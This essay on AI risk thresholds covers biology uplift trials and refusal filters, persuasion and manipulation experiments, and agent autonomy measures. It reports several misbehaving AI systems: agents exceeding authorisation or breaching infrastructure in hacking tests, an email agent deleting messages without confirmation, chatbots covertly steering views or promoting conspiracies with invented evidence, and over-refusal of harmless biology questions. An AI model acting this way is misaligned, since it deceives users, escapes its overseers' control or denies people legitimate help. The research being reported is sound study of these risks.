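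Biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the model working alone averaged 4.0. Biologists who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In a previous trial, those who used the still earlier Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The apparent step back from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may again be noise, because each group had only 10 to 12 people. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its hours over four days instead of three.

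A falling number of critical failures in a protocol is hard to translate into danger, because the danger also depends on whether the user can find and repair mistakes. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, an attacker who followed a protocol blindly would get nothing whether it had seven failures, four, or two, as the best protocols did. Harm could then stay near zero while the score improves steadily, and rise abruptly when the last failures disappear. Someone who can repair mistakes, though, would get much more help from a protocol with four failures than from one with seven.

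The most direct evidence on expertise comes from a mid-2026 exercise in which Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a skilled AI user and asked the pairs to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours and access to the model Mythos 5. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40–95 working days without AI.

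This suggests that the model can stand in for years of specialised study, which would help plant scientists but also raises concerns about weapons. But with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. The time saved is also the graders' estimate, not the result of a comparison with teams that worked without AI.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The two rounds fit the view that the model closes most of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist. No novices took part, so the results don't show whether the model closes the gap between a novice and a biologist.

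### Why experts may become dangerous first

Novices have the most to learn, so relative uplift can be largest for them, but they are also the furthest from success. As an invented example, suppose a project has ten difficult steps and fails if any step fails. A novice has a 30% chance of getting each step right, and an expert has an 80% chance. Each new generation of AI halves everyone's failure rate at every step.

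| | Novice's chance of completing the project | Expert's chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.0006% | 11% |
| First generation | 1.3% | 35% |
| Second generation | 15% | 60% |

The first generation of AI makes the novice more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed, but this adds little more than one percentage point to the novice's chance. It makes the expert only about three times as likely to succeed, which adds 24 percentage points. If society can tolerate at most a 20% chance of success per attempt, the expert exceeds that limit with the first generation, while the novice remains below it even with the second.

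The total harm also depends on how many people try. With the first generation, novices would add more successful projects than experts if at least 18 novices tried for every expert who did. With the second, four would be enough. As models improve, the risk can therefore spread from a few skilled people to many unskilled ones.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that people with basic university training in biology will gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their later work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before, which raises the limit of what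 the best-qualified people can do.

Anthropic's tests of attack planning support the same conclusion. Using Mythos Preview, biologists from outside the weapons field produced only plans with critical shortcomings, while experts in biological defence and related fields consistently produced largely feasible ones. The comparison is not fair, however, because the experts rated the feasibility of their own plans, while independent graders judged the others. Anthropic also assumes that experts could find a credible route without AI, so a feasible plan from an expert is not in itself evidence of uplift.

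There is also some evidence against the pattern. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helps most where the user knows least. One warned that people may get this impression because they don't notice errors outside their own field. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical expert gave the model a 2 for uplift, meaning it saves meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for rare insights that only a world leader in the field could provide.

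The evidence lacks a laboratory trial with trained people. Hong and colleagues measured hands-on work by novices, and Anthropic measured written plans by biologists. AI could add only modestly to the danger if it saves an expert weeks of reading but doesn't help with the months of laboratory work that follow. It could add much more if it also helps the expert recover from failed experiments.

### What it costs to draw a line

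Developers can release a highly capable model and block access to the dangerous part of its knowledge. How much benefit they lose depends on how well their filters distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the two can look very similar. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Blocked questions go to a weaker model, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. In August 2026 the company refined the filter and cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85%. The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

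Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, provide a way to measure both sides of this trade-off. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three risk tiers:

- 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse for general users.
- 149 prompts on research that has legitimate uses but could be misused, which a model should answer only for verified researchers.
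- 144 prompts on harmless biology, some of it deliberately close to the boundary, which a model should answer for everyone.

The first two tiers form the hazardous set, and a model's score is the share of those prompts it refuses. Across 52 models, scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused clustered near the boundary with the hazardous set, so the refusals mainly affected people who ask about viruses, biosafety and similar subjects rather than biology students in general.

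The line between what a model answers and what it refuses can move within days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the BioTIER test, which SecureBio developed, during October and early November 2026. On October 29, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts. On November 5 it answered 56.7% and still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Another model, Grok 4.7, refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October but only about 80% a month later.

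| Early November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous prompts refused | about 99% | about 80% |
| Hazardous prompts answered (of 398) | about 4 | about 80 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 56.7% | 97–99% |
| Harmless prompts refused (of 144) | about 62 | 1 to 4 |

The two kinds of mistake are similar in number on the test, but harmless questions are far more common in real use. If 1 in every 10,000 biology questions were hazardous, then out of a million questions Opus 5.5 would stop about 19 more hazardous ones than Grok 4.7 and turn away about 413,000 more harmless ones. The actual number of extra refusals would be much lower, because many of the harmless test prompts are close to the boundary and most everyday questions aren't. Even so, the strict setting is justified only if a hazardous answer is thousands of times worse than a refused harmless question, which it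 might well be for a weapon that could kill millions of people.

The changes to Opus 5.5 matter more for the benefit-harm curve than the contrast with Grok. In the same hypothetical traffic, one week's improvement would have spared about 194,000 harmless questions with almost no loss of protection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier gone from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. A better filter moves the peak of the curve to a higher capability level, because society can keep more of the benefit for the same harm. Because filters change, a regulator who measures the trade-off only at launch may soon be relying on an outdated result.

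BioTIER records only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. Its results also show how little one strict developer can achieve alone, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. A strict filter therefore protects only against misuse of what the filtered model knows and the unfiltered ones don't. That difference may be large for the most capable models, but a refusal test can't measure it.

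Verified access is another way to reduce the burden of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. But credential checks are least useful against the people who may become dangerous first, trained biologists with laboratories, because they are the applicants such a programme is meant to admit.

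### Evidence from real use

Volunteers in a trial may behave differently from people with a purpose of their own, so evidence from real use is valuable. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying research cases. These make the concern more than hypothetical, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people did similar work without raising any alarm.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. Someone who got worrying help from a model might have found the same help in a textbook, or might have failed without it, and we can't tell which from the case alone. Companies can't see what people do with models downloaded from elsewhere, and the number of reported cases can rise because monitoring has improved. Such reports are most useful for correcting the design of trials, for instance by showing which kinds of people ask for help and at what stage of their work.

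### Bounds on the turning point

The models of mid-2025 probably did not multiply novices' success at a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6. That is reassuring about those models, but it is weaker than "no significant effect" sounds. A regulator who had decided in advance that a doubling was too much could not have declared them safe, because the uncertainty interval includes 2.

The bound also applies only to the tasks in the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and AI might help more or less with those. Above all, the bound is weak evidence of how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help.

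There is no comparable bound for experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams that are developing new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of its assessment depends on human testers seeing the model fall short in strategic judgment, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such opinions can reveal a trend, but not the probability of harm. No published trial rules out that the strongest current models would already be past the peak if anyone could use them without safeguards.

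No trial shows, either, that AI models have passed the point where more biology knowledge adds more harm than benefit. To locate that point, a regulator would need to measure harm and benefit in the same unit, but the harm studies count completed tasks and critical failures, while the benefit studies count efficient procedures and proteins that bind. Converting these counts into lives saved or lost requires assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how many designs would become medicines, and those assumptions are at least as uncertain as the trial results.

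## Is there a level at which persuasion becomes dangerous, or does the method matter more?

Persuasion takes effect during a conversation, whereas an attacker who gets help with biology still has months of laboratory work to do. Researchers can therefore measure persuasion directly by asking people what they believe before and after the conversation. Such experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants, have shown how persuasive AI can help people and how it can mislead them.

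### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report two replications of experiments they published in 2024. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a model that responded with evidence. In the first replication, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it.

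The original experiments reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average of 0.45 across nine trials of this kind. The typical effect is smaller than the first results suggested, but still large for a single conversation.

To find out why the conversations work, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. The effect did not clearly weaken when the model's replies were half as long, or when participants knew that the model would try to change their minds. A single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Most of these comparisons would have missed a loss smaller than about half the effect, so they show that facts matter most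 but don't rule out smaller contributions from other causes.

The method also works on recent events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations with AI increased trust in the official explanation of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. They did not change support for political violence, which was already near the bottom of the scale. Other researchers have used AI conversations to address doubts about vaccines, but people who change their opinion about vaccines do not necessarily get vaccinated.

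### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for it or against it. With OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against. A version without safeguards was about equally persuasive in both directions. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

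The symmetry was not perfect. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The harm was also reversible, as belief fell below its starting level when a second conversation corrected the model's false claims. Outside an experiment, though, misled people may never get such a correction.

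If a model is equally good at moving people towards the truth and away from it, making it more persuasive magnifies its net effect, whether good or bad. Suppose each conversation moves a person by *P* points, and a share *s* of conversations moves people towards the truth while the rest move them away. The average net benefit per conversation is then *P* × (2*s* − 1). If 70% of conversations move people towards the truth, this is 0.4*P*, which rises with persuasive power. If only 40% do, it is −0.2*P*, and every increase in power makes things worse. Net benefit would rise and then fall only if more persuasive models misled people more often, or if harm grew faster than persuasive power.

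### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of the subject is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

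Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the increase was only 0.32 points, and the interval included zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably about equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much from size alone, so compute is a poor proxy for persuasive power.

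Training specifically for persuasion can make a small model as persuasive as a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models.

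A model's instructions also matter. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Why the more persuasive methods lowered accuracy

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. They rated 81% as accurate, and the average score was 77 out of 100. Accuracy tended to fall, however, when they used methods that made models more persuasive:

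- When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.
- The newer version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than the older one, made 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims.
- Choosing replies by their predicted effect lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the openly available models.

All three methods made people hear more claims or respond more to them, and the number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The false claims may instead be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

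The most persuasive combination of settings moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. Under those settings the model made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. On average, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant would therefore have heard roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

This looks like a possible turning point, because false claims increased faster than true ones. But accuracy does not have to fall as persuasive power rises. Among models that the researchers refined in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasive power about the same. A developer can therefore reach the same level of persuasion by methods that leave the model more or less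 truthful, and each method has its own benefit-harm curve.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who persuade for sport or for a living. All of them communicated in writing, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

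| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The advantage came largely from speed. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

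Participants' suspicion that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they heard, and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasive AI can also change what people do. In the same study, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

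The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Telling a model to give facts about the issue worked well on opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures of eight strategies. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. Even so, regulators cannot assume that a model has a single level of persuasive power, or that they can identify the model best at getting people to act by testing effects on opinions.

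### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to influence what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to examine and reject them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

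Under this definition, manipulation is a harm in itself because it disregards a person's ability to decide. It may cause a second harm if the person then acts against their own interests. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act focuses on the second harm. It bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". An attempt that fails or does only slight damage can fall outside the ban.

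To measure both kinds of harm, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants made decisions about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that favoured one option. The other two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

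The AI's effectiveness compared with the cards varied a great deal by subject. It was highest on investments, lower on public policy and lowest on health. When the researchers had not asked the model to manipulate, people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement were less likely to become surer of it after talking to the AI than after reading the cards. Participants found the model repetitive on health, and the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. The weak result on health may therefore be due more to the test than to the subject.

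Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, for example, participants in India were more willing to act on their choice, although their beliefs had strengthened less. Safety test results from one country can therefore be wrong for another.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Yet the model changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. One likely reason is that the researchers counted every change of mind as a success, including those caused by ordinary arguments. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings.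 These are only correlations. The model might, for example, have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

The number of manipulative tactics a model uses therefore does not reliably predict how many people it will persuade. The count is still useful to a regulator who considers manipulation wrong whether or not it succeeds.

### Whether models will try to persuade people to do harm

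Testing whether AI can recruit real people into terrorism would be unethical, so the research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 600 statements, from harmless opinions about cake to calls for kidnapping. Researchers ask one model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and another model judges whether it tried.

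In August 2025 even a cautious model, Claude Opus 4, attempted persuasion on about 30% of the most harmful statements. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports rates close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests when it reasoned briefly before answering and about 25% when it reasoned at length.

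The drop for GPT and Claude shows that developers can make models refuse without making them less capable of persuasion in general. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still argued for conspiracy theories in most cases, and FAR.AI found that further training on harmful examples removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals.

For extreme topics, a model's willingness to persuade may matter more than its skill, because even a tiny success rate could lead to deaths. Skill is also harder to establish than willingness. Google reported no significant evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. But Kowal and colleagues point out that, on one measure, the odds of changing someone's mind had more than doubled, and that the test had too few participants to confirm the increase.

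### Small effects on many people

In all these experiments, participants agreed to discuss a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on it.

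The hidden campaign moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, and the interval around that estimate just touched zero. A single open conversation about basic income at the end of the study moved a comparison group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have moved about 1% of votes in the intended direction and the open conversation 21%.

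The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to mention basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of users in the hidden campaign never saw a mention of it. The results are reassuring about covert influence on subjects people seldom discuss, but less so about subjects that come up every day.

A tiny effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 20 million of the 50 million voters in a referendum use the same chatbot. If a hidden campaign sways 1% of those users, it changes 200,000 votes. An open campaign whose conversations each have a 21% chance of changing a vote would have to talk to about 950,000 people to change as many. A limit on how much a model may persuade in one conversation could stop the open campaign but miss the hidden one.

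The 1% estimate is uncertain. Its interval runs from a 1.6% loss to a 3.7% gain, or from 320,000 votes lost to 740,000 gained in this example.

Influence on this scale need not be deliberate. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the researchers had not told the model to persuade them. A rule against deliberate deception would not cover such shifts. A ban limited to significant harm would not cover them either if officials assess the harm one person at a time.

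### A limit on persuasive power or a rule on means

The case for limiting persuasive power is that no one has to judge what is true or whether a tactic is unfair. A limit would also cover harms that involve very few people. For example, a highly persuasive system could do great damage in one honest-sounding conversation by talking a safety inspector into approving something dangerous. Google DeepMind (2026) has adopted an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

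A limit on methods would instead prohibit deception, manipulation or hidden aims, however persuasive the model is. Costello and colleagues tested a simple version by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief in them by 4.55 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 10.98 points.

These figures allow a rough comparison with a limit that halves persuasive power in both directions. The table shows how many points, on average, a conversation moves people away from conspiracy theories under three invented mixtures of use.

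| Conversations against and for conspiracy theories | No rule | Persuasive power halved | Truthful arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against, 1 for | 7.9 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 against, 1 for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1 against, 4 for | −6.9 | −3.5 | −1.4 |

The truthfulness rule does better in all three cases. Where most use is beneficial, the rule loses almost none of the benefit, while the limit on power loses half. Where most use is harmful, the rule prevents more of the harm. The comparison assumes that every model follows the rule and that a one-point change in belief matters equally in either direction.

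Developers can build this kind of restraint into a model. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

But truthful statements can still mislead. Some of the 4.55 points came from accurate facts that the model had selected or combined to suggest a false conclusion. In the earlier experiments without the truthfulness rule, even the most accurate quarter of conversations arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by about 11 points. A rule that prohibits only false claims would not cover this, so regulators would also have to judge whether an argument is misleading as a whole. Such a rule also would not stop someone from using true statements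 to encourage violence. Preventing that requires limits on what models will advocate.

Enforcement is a problem for both approaches. A propagandist can run an openly available model without a truthfulness instruction. They can also train a small model to be more persuasive, as the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues showed, so limiting only the largest models would not keep persuasive AI out of their hands. The petition results also complicate a limit on persuasive power, because a model could pass a test of how much it changes opinions and still be very good at getting people to act.

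No experiment has found a level at which persuasive power suddenly becomes dangerous. The evidence so far supports regulating methods of persuasion first, and using tests of persuasive power to signal when those rules need to be stricter. That judgment could change if a future model shifted people's views by 40 or 50 points at a time, because even rare misuse would then be serious.

Limits on the speed and length of AI replies are also worth testing, at least in political campaigns and fundraising. Inspectors could check compliance without judging whether the AI's claims are true. Holding AI to a human pace reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points. Halving the length of replies did not clearly make AI conversations less effective at countering conspiracy theories, but that experiment could have missed a substantial loss.

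Inspecting a chatbot is a better way to find a hidden campaign than testing how persuasive it is. The chatbot that secretly argued about basic income differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions. An inspector could have discovered the aim by reading them, whereas measuring the chatbot's effect took more than 2,500 people and gave an uncertain result. If a developer had introduced the aim through training, it would be much harder to find.

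## How much autonomy is too much, and can the middle be the most dangerous part?

Autonomy can mean how long and complex a task an AI system can finish alone, which is a capability, or how much a person lets it do without approval, which is a choice. A weak system may have a great deal of freedom while a very able one has almost none, for instance because a programmer confirms every command before it runs.

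*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. As autonomy grows, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver of risky steps, and finally an observer who can only watch and press stop. A developer can offer the same model at any of these levels, so a regulator could limit an agent's autonomy without limiting its capability.

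### How long a task can AI finish alone?

The best-known measure of autonomy as a capability is the 50% time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the time horizon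 and *k* measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can keep working, and models usually finish a task several times faster. A model's chance of success near its horizon also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

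Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator who had drawn a line at 24 hours couldn't have told whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The interval is so wide because the test contained few tasks that the model could not do. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

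METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test.

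ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the earlier results and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any model's position on it. The horizons also depend on how the data are analyzed, and those of recent models fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March.

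Hours are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a regulator set the limit at a tenth of the dangerous horizon, the safety margin would be much thinner for a 30-minute horizon than for a 5-hour one.

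### Horizons on real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that the companies' models complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

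Part of that gap may exist because Naam converted scores on a general index into METR horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured, and because some of the work that staff assign may be impossible for anyone. But METR's own results also suggest a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

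A legal limit on autonomy set in hours would have to name the kind of work it covers. A system with a time horizon of a week on programming tasks with checkable results may have a horizon of only minutes on messy office work, and either kind of work could be dangerous.

### How much independence do people grant?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works without stopping. The typical stretch between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

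Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be better or worse supervision, depending on how much they notice. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may have been fine, or people may have stopped reading them.

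More autonomy has brought gains. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

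In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for confirmation. The inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The case is minor, but it shows that an agent can end up acting with much more autonomy than its user chose.

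More serious cases involved hacking. METR investigated how agents behaved in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's account of another breach, this one of OpenAI's own infrastructure, during a test of hacking ability on July 19. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when facing a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result holds outside the test, a more capable model can safely have more freedom than its predecessor, and a limit on capability alone would be a poor guide to how much autonomy is safe.

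### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control users give an AI system, the greater the risk to people. Their scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what a program does next to systems that write and run their own code without human limits. At each step up, a mistake can do more harm before anyone notices it. An agent that invents a fact, for example, may act on it in several programs under the user's name, whereas a chat model would only mislead one reader.

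Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. People checked the alarm against other sources and found the error. A fully autonomous system might have launched a response. Mitchell and colleagues would accept partially autonomous agents as long as people keep meaningful control.

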